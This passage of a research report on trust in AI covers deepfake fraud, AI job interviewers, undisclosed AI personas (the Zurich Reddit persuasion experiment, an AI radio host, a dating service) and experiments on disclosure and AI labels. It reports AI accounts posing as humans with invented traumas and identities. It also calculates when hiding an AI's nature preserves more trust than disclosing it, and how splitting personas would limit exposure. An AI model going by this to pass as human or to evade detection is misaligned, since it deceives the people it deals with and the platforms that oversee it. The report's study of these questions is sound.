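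The case proves that synthetic video can be good enough to deceive someone, but it doesn't show how often such frauds succeed, since failed ones rarely make the news. It also doesn't show how well people can tell a live synthetic face from a real one, because the fakes never had to hold a conversation.

Newer avatars can hold a live conversation. For *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), researchers at the Technical University of Munich built an AI job interviewer that had a face, replied in real time, took turns and clarified its questions. They varied whether its apparent race and sex matched the participant's. An operator can therefore, at almost no cost, make such an interviewer look as if it shares a person's background. The interviews were simulated, so participants could not lose a job by trusting the interviewer or by walking out.

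### Job interviews with an AI

In the largest field test of a synthetic voice, people knew the voice was a machine. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The jobs paid about $280 to $435 a month. Between March and June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications, 67,056 of them eligible. The researchers randomly assigned the eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent called Anna, or a choice between the two.

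Anna said at the start of each call that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, who covered up to 14 topics in 10 to 20 minutes and could adapt their follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
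| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Interviews that covered the required ground | 39% | 42% |
| Applicants surveyed who reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

Applicants the AI interviewed were 18 per cent more likely to start a job and 17 per cent more likely to stay at least a month. Most of PSG's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be worse. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive.

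Part of the rise in offers might come from recruiters being kinder to applicants they did not have to question themselves, since they judged the AI's interviews from recordings but conducted the human-led ones. But if they had simply become too lenient, the extra hires should have left sooner. Instead, among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6 per cent more likely to be employed a month later (p = 0.036). The firm supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, and Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

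About a quarter of applicants came to a recruitment site, where either a human recruiter interviewed them face to face or the AI interviewed them by telephone in the same building. This part of the study compares meeting a human with talking to a machine, but the main results combine these applicants with those who had telephone interviews. In a survey that only 14 per cent of those invited completed, applicants rated the AI's interviews as less natural than the human recruiters' but about equal in comfort and stress.

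When applicants had the choice, 78 per cent chose to be interviewed by the AI. The AI phoned those who had not chosen in time, explained how it worked and asked them to choose, so some may have picked it just to get the interview over with. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says the AI appeals to applicants because it is always available. Applicants with lower test scores were also more likely to pick it, perhaps because they expected a human to judge them more harshly.

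Five per cent of the applicants assigned to the AI ended the interview because they would not talk to a machine, and technical problems affected another 7 per cent. Dropout was much higher in *Better Together* (2025), where a company invited 4,323 applicants to an AI interview and 1,108 (26 per cent) completed it. Many people may have dropped out because of the length, since those interviews took 30 to 40 minutes. There was no human version for comparison.

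Applicants did not need to trust Anna much. They wanted the job, knew a human would decide, and told the AI things they would have told any recruiter. Their trust was mostly in the firm. Jabarian and Henkel mention another experiment in which AI agents were worse than humans at collecting debts by telephone, where the caller wants people to give up money they would rather keep. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, warns that one provider, one labour market and one kind of job are a narrow basis for wider claims.

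### Checking that someone is real

The simplest defence is to check through another channel, as the Arup employee eventually did. A company can require staff to call back on a number they already have before making any large payment. Families and colleagues can agree on a code word that a caller must give. A call-back fails if the fraudster has also taken over the telephone number, and a code word fails once someone leaks it. Both defences also depend on earlier arrangements. Old friends can use them easily, but a newcomer has no number on file and no code word, which makes it harder for any newcomer, human or machine, to gain trust from a distance.

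PSG uses AI to interview candidates, but some other employers have gone back to interviewing in person to make sure that candidates are who they claim to be and are not reading out answers from a language model.

Proof-of-personhood schemes try to replace the meeting with a credential. Each human gets one and can use it online to prove that they are a distinct person without giving a name. World, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, issues such credentials after scanning a person's irises. Platforms that required one could stop a single system from posing as 10,000 people, because it would need 10,000 people's credentials. But the platforms could not tell whether a credential's owner was writing the messages. The Chinese dating studio already hired real people to appear beside its personas, and a similar operator could probably rent credentials too. Such a scheme would do more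 to limit the number of invented people than to keep machines out.

### Does being there become more valuable?

A video call used to be good evidence because it was hard to fake. Suppose that one in ten unusual requests for payment is fraudulent, and that 95 per cent of honest senders will appear on video if asked. If 1 per cent of fraudsters can fake the call, then a sender who appears is a fraudster about once in 860 cases, since

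(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0012

If half of fraudsters can fake the call, the same formula gives 0.055, or about one case in 18. The call is then almost worthless as a check, although it may be just as pleasant as before. These numbers are only illustrative, but a call becomes weaker evidence whenever faking one gets easier.

Meeting in person remains good proof of identity, so it becomes more valuable relative to video as video gets easier to fake. It also still shows commitment, since nobody can be in two places at once. But people will not fly across the world to confirm someone's identity when calling them back would be enough. Meeting in person therefore gains the most value when the parties have had no earlier contact and have a lot at stake, as when an investor first meets a founder. Its other benefits will not necessarily grow, because live video already comes close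 to meeting in person in most experiments on trust.

A robot could supply some of what a meeting in person offers, such as eye contact, undivided attention and a body in the room. It could not yet pass for a human at close range, so it would suit only an AI that is open about being a machine. Its presence would also show little commitment, because the operator could send many others at the same time.

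A hired human is more practical. An AI could pay someone to attend a meeting, shake hands and report back. But the people she met would trust her rather than the AI. She could misreport what they said or ask for more money, and if she took another job, their trust would go with her, just as a former Senate aide keeps her connections when she changes firms.

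## What happens when people learn that they were dealing with a machine?

People who discover that a supposed human was a machine are often angry, and so are journalists and strangers who hear about it. Less is known about what the deceived people did next. In the best-known cases nobody reported how many of them left, and the main experiment on late disclosure measured trust only immediately after they were told.

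### Koko's co-written sympathy

Koko is a service where volunteers send short messages of support to people in emotional distress. In October 2022 it let volunteers use GPT-3 to draft replies, which they could edit, send or reject. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, the test reached about 4,000 people and produced some 30,000 messages before Koko ended it after a few days. Recipients rated these messages higher than those volunteers wrote alone, and response times halved.

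On 6 January 2023 Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, described the test on Twitter and wrote that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work". Many readers took this to mean that Koko had tricked people in distress, who recoiled when they found out. The medical ethicist Art Caplan, in *Hidden use of ChatGPT in online mental health counseling raises ethical concerns*, said that anyone who wanted to set back the use of AI in mental health should start exactly this way. Morris then told Gizmodo that by "people" he had meant himself and his team, who found the messages sterile. He said users had known all along, because each message carried a note that "Koko Bot" had helped to write it.

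If Morris is right, the case tells us little about discovery, because the people who "learned" were the ones running the test. But it is doubtful how much users understood. Kowatek's *ChatGPT used by mental health tech app in AI experiment with users*, a repost of an NBC News report, states that the note did not explain what Koko Bot was. Koko had also promised "real people who truly get you", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Recipients who understood the note liked the messages anyway, while those who missed it thought they were rating human sympathy. Morris had no official data to share that might show how many people were in each group.

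### Invented people on r/changemyview

In the best-documented case, a University of Zurich team ran AI accounts from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award a "delta" to whoever persuaded them. According to the anonymous researchers' unpublished summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models drafted 16 replies to each post, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a delay of around 15 minutes. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply.

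| Who replied | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI given only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI also given the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI trained on replies that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI that was given guesses about the poster's background did better than 99 per cent of the forum's regular commenters. But it did no better than the AI that was given only the post, so the guesses added nothing the team could detect. The rates may be too high. The team commented on 1,061 posts but dropped 583 that had since disappeared, and people who had changed their minds may have been more likely to leave their posts up. A delta is also easy to give, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted.

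The accounts often claimed experiences they had not had. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 per cent claimed an identity, such as immigrant, veteran or lawyer, about 65 per cent appealed to personal experience, and only 4 per cent cited formal credentials. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that one account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and another a Black man critical of the Black Lives Matter movement. People listen to such speakers because of what they have been through. We can't tell how much these claims contributed to the deltas, since the released comments don't show which version of the AI wrote each one.

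The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. On 26 April the moderators told the members, who numbered 3.8 million (Ho, 2025). Their post drew about 1,500 comments, and Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some of them discussed trust. The moderators objected especially to the invented trauma survivors and the profiling of posters. The researchers had also falsely told the models that users had consented, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

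Reddit's chief legal officer called the team's conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and moved to make formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The university judged the harm to be minor but gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The team at first defended the study as too important to forgo. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the team then apologised, abandoned publication and permanently stopped using the data.

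### A radio presenter with no past

From November 2024, the Sydney radio station CADA broadcast a four-hour weekday music show with a presenter called Thy. The show reached at least 72,000 people in one month's ratings, according to an Australian Financial Review report that Slashdot summarised. Thy was an AI persona whose voice came from an employee of the station's owner, ARN. The Independent's *Australian radio station secretly used an AI host for six months* reported that the station kept this from listeners for about six months.

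RadioInfo reported that rumours had circulated in the industry for a while. *Meet Thy*, published in the newsletter The Carpet after a tip-off, reported that a search for traces of the presenter found her mentioned only on websites belonging to CADA and ARN. The newspaper published the story in April 2025. A human presenter would normally have left some trace of earlier jobs, friends or schooling. An undisclosed AI presenter needs an invented past, and people can check whether anyone remembers it.

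Teresa Lim of the Australian Association of Voice Actors said the station had deceived its listeners, according to Mediaweek's *Backlash over ARN use of AI radio host modelled on Asian woman*. She also found it insulting that the company had invented an Asian woman when few real Asian women get such jobs. Startup Daily reported that, several days later, the show's page still did not say Thy was an AI. ARN described the show as a trial that had "reinforced the power of real personalities".

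Lim and her members compete with synthetic voices for work, so their anger is weak evidence of how listeners felt. Listeners had also trusted Thy with very little, since a music presenter mostly chooses songs and talks between them. We would learn more from the case if Thy had been giving financial advice.

### What 2026 adds

The largest known deception from 2026 was by the Chinese dating service whose AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Anthropic, which reported it, does not say how many users found out or what those users did.

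An American Express cardholder trying to sort out a double payment posted screenshots of a chat with "David", who claimed to be human. The customer asked for a haiku and then made a series of absurd requests, and David answered them all. Asianet Newsable's account relies on a single Reddit post and includes no response from the company, and nobody seems to have confirmed it. David may have been a human using a chatbot. If the story is true, the customer got the payment fixed and was angry only about the lie.

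### Owning up and being found out

Experiments can separate the effect of using AI from the effect of hiding it. In a December 2024 experiment for *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults four real social media messages from the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the main US public health agency, on topics such as melanoma and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, humans had made all four messages, so any difference between groups came from what participants read about AI.

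Two groups saw a label stating that AI had generated or edited the messages. A third saw no mention of AI, and a fourth saw a statement that the CDC had not used it. The fifth group saw no label, but after the last message they read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such messages and had decided not to disclose it. Everyone then rated the CDC on a scale from 1 to 7.

Late disclosure lowered the CDC's trustworthiness by 0.50 points more than an upfront label did (p < .001). That difference is about a third of the typical spread between participants' ratings. But the upfront label made the messages 0.18 points less credible.

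It is less clear whether the label alone also reduced the CDC's trustworthiness. Long and colleagues report that disclosure cut it by 0.18 points, but later say that early disclosure had no effect on it. Both can be true if the 0.18 is an average over all three groups that learned of AI use. Two groups with no loss and one with a loss of 0.50 would average 0.17.

The researchers also say that participants who saw a label learned 17 per cent less, which overstates the effect. It appears that their odds of answering a question correctly were 17 per cent lower. Participants got about 79 per cent of the questions right overall, and that drop in odds would reduce the figure to about 76 per cent.

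In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann report a similar pattern across 13 experiments. People trusted supervisors, professors, analysts and investment funds less when these disclosed using AI, and less still when a third party exposed it. The loss of trust from disclosure was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. The summary doesn't include effect sizes, so we can't tell how much worse exposure was than disclosure.

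Both papers concern people and organisations that used AI as a tool. A patient who learns that the CDC used a chatbot can still trust the doctors who work there. But when someone learns that a friend of six months was software, the only human behind the friendship is the operator, who deceived her. The loss of trust could be much larger than in these experiments.

### Why a lie is hard to repair

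Trust can recover from bad behaviour more easily than from a lie about it. Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow showed this in *Promises and Lies* (2006), using a trust game played over several rounds. When a partner behaved badly and then behaved well round after round, trust recovered. When the partner had also deceived the player, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and the same run of good behaviour. A promise to do better sped up recovery, but it helped less if the partner had already lied.

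A plausible reason is that a lie weakens the evidence people would use to decide whether to trust again. A greedy partner can show through his later conduct that he has changed, but a partner who lied may be lying again when he apologises, and his good behaviour may be part of another trick. The game was short, however, and the players were strangers with little at stake. People in long relationships sometimes forgive lies, perhaps because they have more to lose by leaving.

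A man who lies to a friend about money still has their ten years of shared history, but an undisclosed AI would have the additional problem that its history with its partner consists largely of messages from someone who never existed. When people learn the truth, they reread that history, as participants in the week-long chat study did. For example, the AI's sympathy about a bereavement becomes suspect if it had invented a bereavement of its own.

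Some of the trust may survive. If the machine gave a client sound tax advice for a year, the advice was still sound, and she may keep using the machine as she would any good software, even if she no longer considers it a friend. In this report's terms, reliance can outlast interpersonal trust.

### Does the anger last?

Nobody has published good evidence on whether people stay away. The figures that come closest were all taken too early:

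- About 10,000 volunteers had joined Koko in the month before NBC's report, but Morris's posts were only about a week old by then, so most of that month came before the outcry.
- CADA had its second-best Sydney ratings ever, with 14,000 more listeners, in a survey that WorldDAB's *CADA tops DAB+ listening in Sydney* (2025) says ended before the news about Thy broke.
- The reports on r/changemyview give no figures for posts or membership before and after April 2025.

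CADA's ratings suggest that an AI presenter did not drive listeners away while they believed she was human, but they cannot show whether people minded once they knew. People's anger at a company they hardly depend on may fade within weeks, and all three organisations offered something that people wanted for other reasons, such as the music on CADA, which did not change after the story. A companion or adviser whose main appeal was being a particular person would probably lose more.

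People who deceived nobody can also lose trust. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI writing tools for online mental health support, participants expected that once people knew such tools were in use, they would begin to doubt comments that humans had written without help, an effect the paper calls authorship spillover. One participant feared that people seeking support would no longer believe anyone had read their posts. These are predictions from interviews, not observed behaviour, but Sara Gilbert of Cornell University raised the same worry about r/changemyview, whose members now have to wonder whether they are arguing with a real person. If suspicion spreads this way, exposing one machine makes it harder for other undisclosed machines to pass as human and for honest people to gain trust online.

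### Scale and the chance of exposure

We know about these cases because someone made them public, so we can't infer from them how many deceptions go undiscovered. In two of the three, the public learned of the AI's role only because the people responsible disclosed it. The Zurich team reported that no user had suggested that AI might have written its comments. CADA's presenter was on air for months, with tens of thousands of listeners, before a tip-off led to her exposure. Many similar systems may be operating unnoticed, and their operators may not be losing any trust.

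Even a very small risk per relationship adds up, however. Suppose that each relationship has a 0.01 per cent chance in any month of leading to public exposure, and that the relationships are independent of one another. The chance that an operator with n relationships gets through a month unexposed is 0.9999ⁿ. With 10,000 relationships, the chance of exposure is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63

| Relationships | Chance of exposure in a month | Chance of exposure in a year |
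|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| 150 | 1.5% | 16.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 69.9% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% |

At this rate, a human impostor with 150 contacts would probably go undetected for several years, while the machine with 10,000 would last less than two months on average. For the machine to have an even chance of going undetected for a year, the monthly risk of exposure per relationship would have to be about 1 in 170,000. Having more relationships therefore makes exposure more likely and also more damaging, because a single exposure could discredit all of them at once.

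We can combine this with the health-message experiment to estimate when hiding the machine preserves more trust than disclosing it. On the reading least favourable to honesty, an upfront label lowers trust by 0.18 points and exposure lowers it by 0.68 (0.18 plus 0.50). Hiding then preserves more trust on average only while the chance of exposure is below 0.18/0.68, or about 26 per cent. At the assumed rate, the chance passes that level in the first month for a system with 10,000 relationships, in the fourth month for one with 1,000, and after about 20 months for one with 150. These times are only illustrative, because trust in a health agency is a loose stand-in for trust in a friend.

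The 0.01 per cent rate is an assumption, and the evidence is not precise enough to confirm it. The Zurich accounts commented on 1,061 posts without anyone publicly voicing suspicion, which makes a rate above roughly 0.3 per cent per conversation unlikely. But that limit is 30 times the rate in the calculation. The conversations were also brief, and a relationship that lasts for months gives people more chances to notice something.

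The independence assumption is also doubtful. If everyone who becomes suspicious keeps quiet out of embarrassment, or if nobody believes those who speak up, the real risk at scale is lower than the table suggests. An operator can also divide its contacts among personas that nobody could trace to the same source, so that one exposure ruins only a few relationships. But the operator would then lose some of the benefits of scale, because the personas could not openly vouch for one another or make introductions across the whole network.

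Other risks of exposure depend less on what users notice. Rumours from inside the industry helped to expose Thy, and Anthropic found the dating service because its own model was writing the messages. Reddit's spam filters hid the comments of 21 of the Zurich team's 34 accounts, according to Administrata's copy of a 404 Media report, *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. An AI acting for itself might have no staff to start rumours, but it would still need platforms, payment accounts and computing power from companies that can look at what it is doing.

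### Duties to disclose

Several laws now add a legal penalty to the loss of trust.

| Law | In force since | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Systems that interact directly with people must make clear, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are AI, unless this is obvious |
| California's bot law (SB 1001) | July 2019 | Nobody may use a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote |
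| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | January 2026 | Companion apps must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could take it for a human |
| China's rules on human-like AI interaction services | 15 July 2026 | Providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI and not a human |

The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but not this one. Companies that break it can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

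These laws would have covered some of the cases but not others. California's bot law would not have covered the Zurich accounts, which were neither selling anything nor seeking votes, and it might not cover a chatbot that only corrects a payment. The EU's rule on direct interaction fits those accounts much better than it fits a radio presenter, who talks to an audience without conversing with anyone. A separate part of Article 50 requires disclosure of deepfakes, and it might apply to a voice cloned from a real employee. CADA was in Australia, where no such law applied, but RadioInfo pointed out that ElevenLabs, a supplier of synthetic voices, requires disclosure in its terms of use.

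Fraudsters will ignore these rules. If honest companies obey them, people may start to assume that anyone who doesn't disclose being an AI is human, which would help the systems that don't. In Long and colleagues' experiment, people already found messages that did not mention AI about as credible as those that denied using it. A disclosure law will protect people from undisclosed AI systems only if authorities or platforms can detect them.

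## How much do people trust an AI that they know to be one?

An AI that people know to be one can't be exposed later, but their existing beliefs about machines affect how they respond to it. Researchers can measure this by showing people the same message, or the same moves in a game, and changing only what they are told about the source. The resulting change in people's response is the label effect. In experiments so far, it ranges from almost nothing to a loss of nearly a fifth of a player's earnings.

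### Two decades of matched partners

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, which reviewed 162 studies and pooled the results of 146 of them, published between 2003 and 2024. Each study compared people dealing with a machine, such as a chatbot or robot, with people dealing with a human who did the same job equally well. In one study, participants gave an impromptu speech and received feedback from a robot or a human. Both followed the same script, and the human rehearsed to match the robot's pace.

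The table gives some of the results from the team's preprint, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025). The gaps are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means the machine did worse. By convention, a gap of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Response to the partner | Studies | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generosity and help | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
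| Perceived competence | 23 | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Moral concern | 8 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Perceived likeability | 28 | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Trust, from questionnaires | 25 | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Trust, from behaviour | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |

People trusted machines about as much as they trusted humans, but they treated machines worse. In dictator games, where one player decides how to split some money and the other has no say, they gave machines less. They also felt less guilty about how they treated machines.

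The evidence that people trust machines and humans equally is stronger for behaviour than for questionnaire answers. Zhou and colleagues calculated that the behavioural results are about 13 times as likely if there is no difference in trust as if there is one. For the questionnaire results, this ratio, called a Bayes factor, is only 2.8, and statisticians usually want at least 3 before they count it as real support. Zhou and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility that people feel modestly less trust in machines. The questionnaire results also varied between studies, and about 77 per cent of that variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. One reason may be that some questionnaires measure trust in ability and others trust in honesty or goodwill.

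The meta-analysis's measure of trusting behaviour includes depending on a partner's performance under uncertainty, which is closer to reliance. The gap in competence ratings is odd, since the machines had performed as well as the humans. Appearance may explain much of it. The gap was 0.61 where the machine and the human looked different, but only 0.17 where they looked alike, which could be due to chance.

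Most of the agents in the meta-analysis ran on fixed rules or older machine learning, or had a human secretly controlling them. Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024, and none of the generative AI studies they found met their criteria. Most studies also involved only one meeting. The meta-analysis therefore describes how people responded to the idea of a machine partner before they had talked to a fluent one.

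Even when people trust an AI as much as they trust a person, their lack of generosity towards it matters for influence, because relationship capital depends on favours and people may not do favours for an AI they trust.

### When ChatGPT plays for someone else

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to ChatGPT when real money is at stake. In the study, 2,905 participants played five two-player games online, and another 647 tried to tell AI decisions from human ones. In each pair of players, ChatGPT could take over one player's decisions, but that player still received the earnings, so treating ChatGPT unkindly cost a human money.

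| Game | What the figure shows | Human decides for partner | ChatGPT decides for partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | Senders who trusted | 74% | 62% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Players who cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt | Players who cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game | Players who made the most common choice | 69% | 60% |

The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as the two traders' choice between honesty and cheating. In a stag hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but someone who cooperates alone does badly. In a coordination game, the players only need to choose the same option without talking.

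Fewer senders trusted ChatGPT, perhaps because they feared it would keep the money. But receivers in a trust game, who move last and have nothing to fear, also returned about 8 per cent less when ChatGPT had made the sender's decision. In a fifth game, where one player proposes a split that the other can reject, proposers offered about 6 per cent less. Participants said afterwards that they cared less about equality when an AI decided for the other person.

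Dvorak and colleagues tried to reduce the gap by personalising ChatGPT. Before playing, some participants answered seven either-or questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT then made decisions to match their answers. Their partners knew this but treated the personalised ChatGPT no better. Having used ChatGPT before did not significantly reduce people's negative reactions, but people who found AI decisions hard to predict reacted more negatively.

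The reaction disappeared when players did not know whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding. The researchers combined all the games into an index of how far each person's choices raised earnings, which was 0.69 towards a human, 0.65 towards ChatGPT and 0.71 towards an unknown partner. Players let ChatGPT decide 41 per cent of the time when they could do so secretly, and participants expected others to use it. If people had adjusted for a 41 per cent chance of facing ChatGPT, their index would have been about 0.67. Instead they treated a partner who might be ChatGPT as a human. This gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, and players did use ChatGPT slightly more often when it was secret (41 per cent of the time against 38).

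The experiment may overstate the gap. Participants who didn't know about ChatGPT gave one answer, while those who knew gave two, one in case a human was deciding and one in case ChatGPT was. Asking for both may have suggested that the answers should differ.

### A seat at the bargaining table

In Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, groups of three had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split and leave the third out. Each point started at 25.5 pence and lost value until it was worth nothing. Groups played ten rounds, and one random round determined each player's bonus.

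All 2,234 players in the analysis were human, but the researchers told the other players that some of them were AI. Players did not know their own label and could communicate only by proposing or accepting splits. The results below are for groups that included both players labeled as human and players labeled as AI.

| Outcome | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
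| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the deal | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Labelling players as AI reduced their earnings by about 18 per cent, or 0.44 standard deviations. About 29 per cent of the loss came from being left out of deals and 71 per cent from getting worse terms when they were included. Checking only whether people include an AI would therefore miss most of the loss. In an earlier experiment with the same game, by contrast, women earned less than men mainly because other players left them out.

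The AI got lower terms from the first offer. When players labelled human faced one human and one AI opponent, their first offers averaged 3.33 points to the human and 2.39 to the AI. When these players made a deal with only one opponent, they chose the human 62.9 per cent of the time. Players labelled AI chose the human 52.8 per cent of the time, close to even.

Godazgar and colleagues also expected people to keep more points when they made a deal with an AI than with a human. People kept 5.37 points on average with an AI partner and 5.26 with a human one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.089). The difference in points would be significant on the one-sided test the team had planned (p = 0.044), but the matching difference in money would not. So people preferred human partners, though they didn't clearly earn more with either kind.

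The gap did not noticeably shrink over ten rounds, though the players labelled AI were human and had the same incentives as everyone else. But a real AI might bargain differently and might be able to explain itself. The researchers had to exclude nearly a third of the 3,249 people who joined a group, mostly because they dropped out, and could not tell whether the label affected who left. About 9 per cent of the remaining players doubted that the "AI" opponents were really AI, which would make the measured gap too small.

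### Being heard by a machine

Games played with money don't measure how people respond to comfort, which is what most companion apps offer. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people rated AI replies as more supportive than human ones, but felt less heard when they believed an AI had replied. When the replies were labelled accurately, the two effects cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by AI and humans.

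Rubin and colleagues gave all participants AI-written replies, randomly labelled as human or AI. People rated the replies labelled as human as more empathetic, according to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026). The more they suspected that an AI had edited a "human" reply, the less empathetic they found it. A person who uses AI to polish a message of sympathy may therefore get less credit for it.

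Labelling advice as AI-written can also make people trust it less. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), people who thought an AI had written the same medical advice rated it less empathetic (by 0.27 standard deviations) and less reliable (by 0.28), but just as easy to understand. Advice attributed to a human working with an AI was rated no better than advice attributed to an AI alone. These drops are similar in size to the fall in trust in Dvorak and colleagues' trust game, which works out at about 0.26 standard deviations.

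Kleinert and colleagues similarly found that an AI label reduced closeness but did not prevent it. In all these experiments, however, the researchers decided whom people would hear from, whereas outside a laboratory people usually choose for themselves.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether that matters. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random, told them which kind it was, and had them exchange text messages for five minutes. They instructed both the AI and human partners to be supportive and empathetic. One experiment used GPT-4o and the other used Claude Opus 4.6. The combined analysis covered 944 people.

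Most participants chose the AI (70 per cent in one experiment and 63 per cent in the other). They expected humans to be more supportive but also more judgemental, and AI to be better at keeping what they said confidential. So people may prefer to confide some things in a machine because they feel less exposed and therefore need less trust.

Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it gave ratings 0.72 points higher for empathy and 1.22 points higher for satisfaction than those who got a human. Among people who had wanted a human, the AI did no better than a human on empathy, enjoyment or the wish to continue. It scored higher on satisfaction, but only when the researchers combined the two experiments. The AI did not behave differently in the two groups, and the empathy ratings that another language model gave its replies did not differ between them.

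The study may not establish its title's claim that AI support is better "only when chosen", because Shi and colleagues randomly assigned the partner but not the choice. The people who chose the AI differed from the rest before the conversation began, and already expected it to be less judgemental. AI support may work best for people who think well of it, whether or not they get to choose it. The human partners were also untrained strangers from the same experiment, and people who had hoped for a human and got one reported less support than they had expected. The AI therefore faced an easier comparison than it would have with friends or therapists.

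Whether people choose an AI also depends on the alternative. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports a preference for humans, whereas most of Shi and colleagues' participants preferred the AI. Shi and colleagues suggest that people worry more about a stranger's judgement when they expect a conversation than when they expect a single reply.

### Does it help to seem more human?

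A company could try to overcome the label by making its AI seem more human without hiding what it is. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues tested this in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) with 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, GPT-4o, and chatted with it in their own language for at least four minutes about everyday topics such as food.

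The researchers varied the chatbot's design and manner. A humanlike design gave it a name, a human emoji, informal language and uneven reply times. A sociable manner added warmth, empathy and questions about the user. Together, the two raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, but did not significantly change how competent or intelligent people thought it was.

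Participants then played a trust game with the chatbot, using 100 points that they could exchange for money. They sent almost exactly the same amount to the most humanlike chatbot as to the least humanlike one (p = 0.969). Each group had about 600 people, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more. But people wrote more messages to the most humanlike version, so a friendly manner can hold someone's attention without making them more willing to risk money.

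The study is good evidence that a few minutes of charm do not make people trust an AI, but the game was a severe test. The researchers told participants that the AI wanted to maximise its own points and that nobody knew how it made decisions. People told the same things about a charming stranger might also keep their money. The study had no human partner for comparison, so it shows that human features did not increase trust in the chatbot, but not how much less people trusted it than they would have trusted a human.

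Results varied between countries. In Brazil, the humanlike versions made people more likely to say that they trusted the AI, would use it again and could see it as a friend. In Japan, the humanlike design without the sociable manner made people less likely to say each of these things. With only about 100 people per version in each country, these differences are suggestive at best.

In an earlier part of the study, with 1,100 people in ten countries, three quarters rated the chatbot as conscious to some degree when asked. But when people described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness, while 32 per cent mentioned the flow of conversation. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that people see the chatbot as acting by choice, which they may have to do before they can trust it in Mayer and colleagues' sense.

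### Why the results disagree

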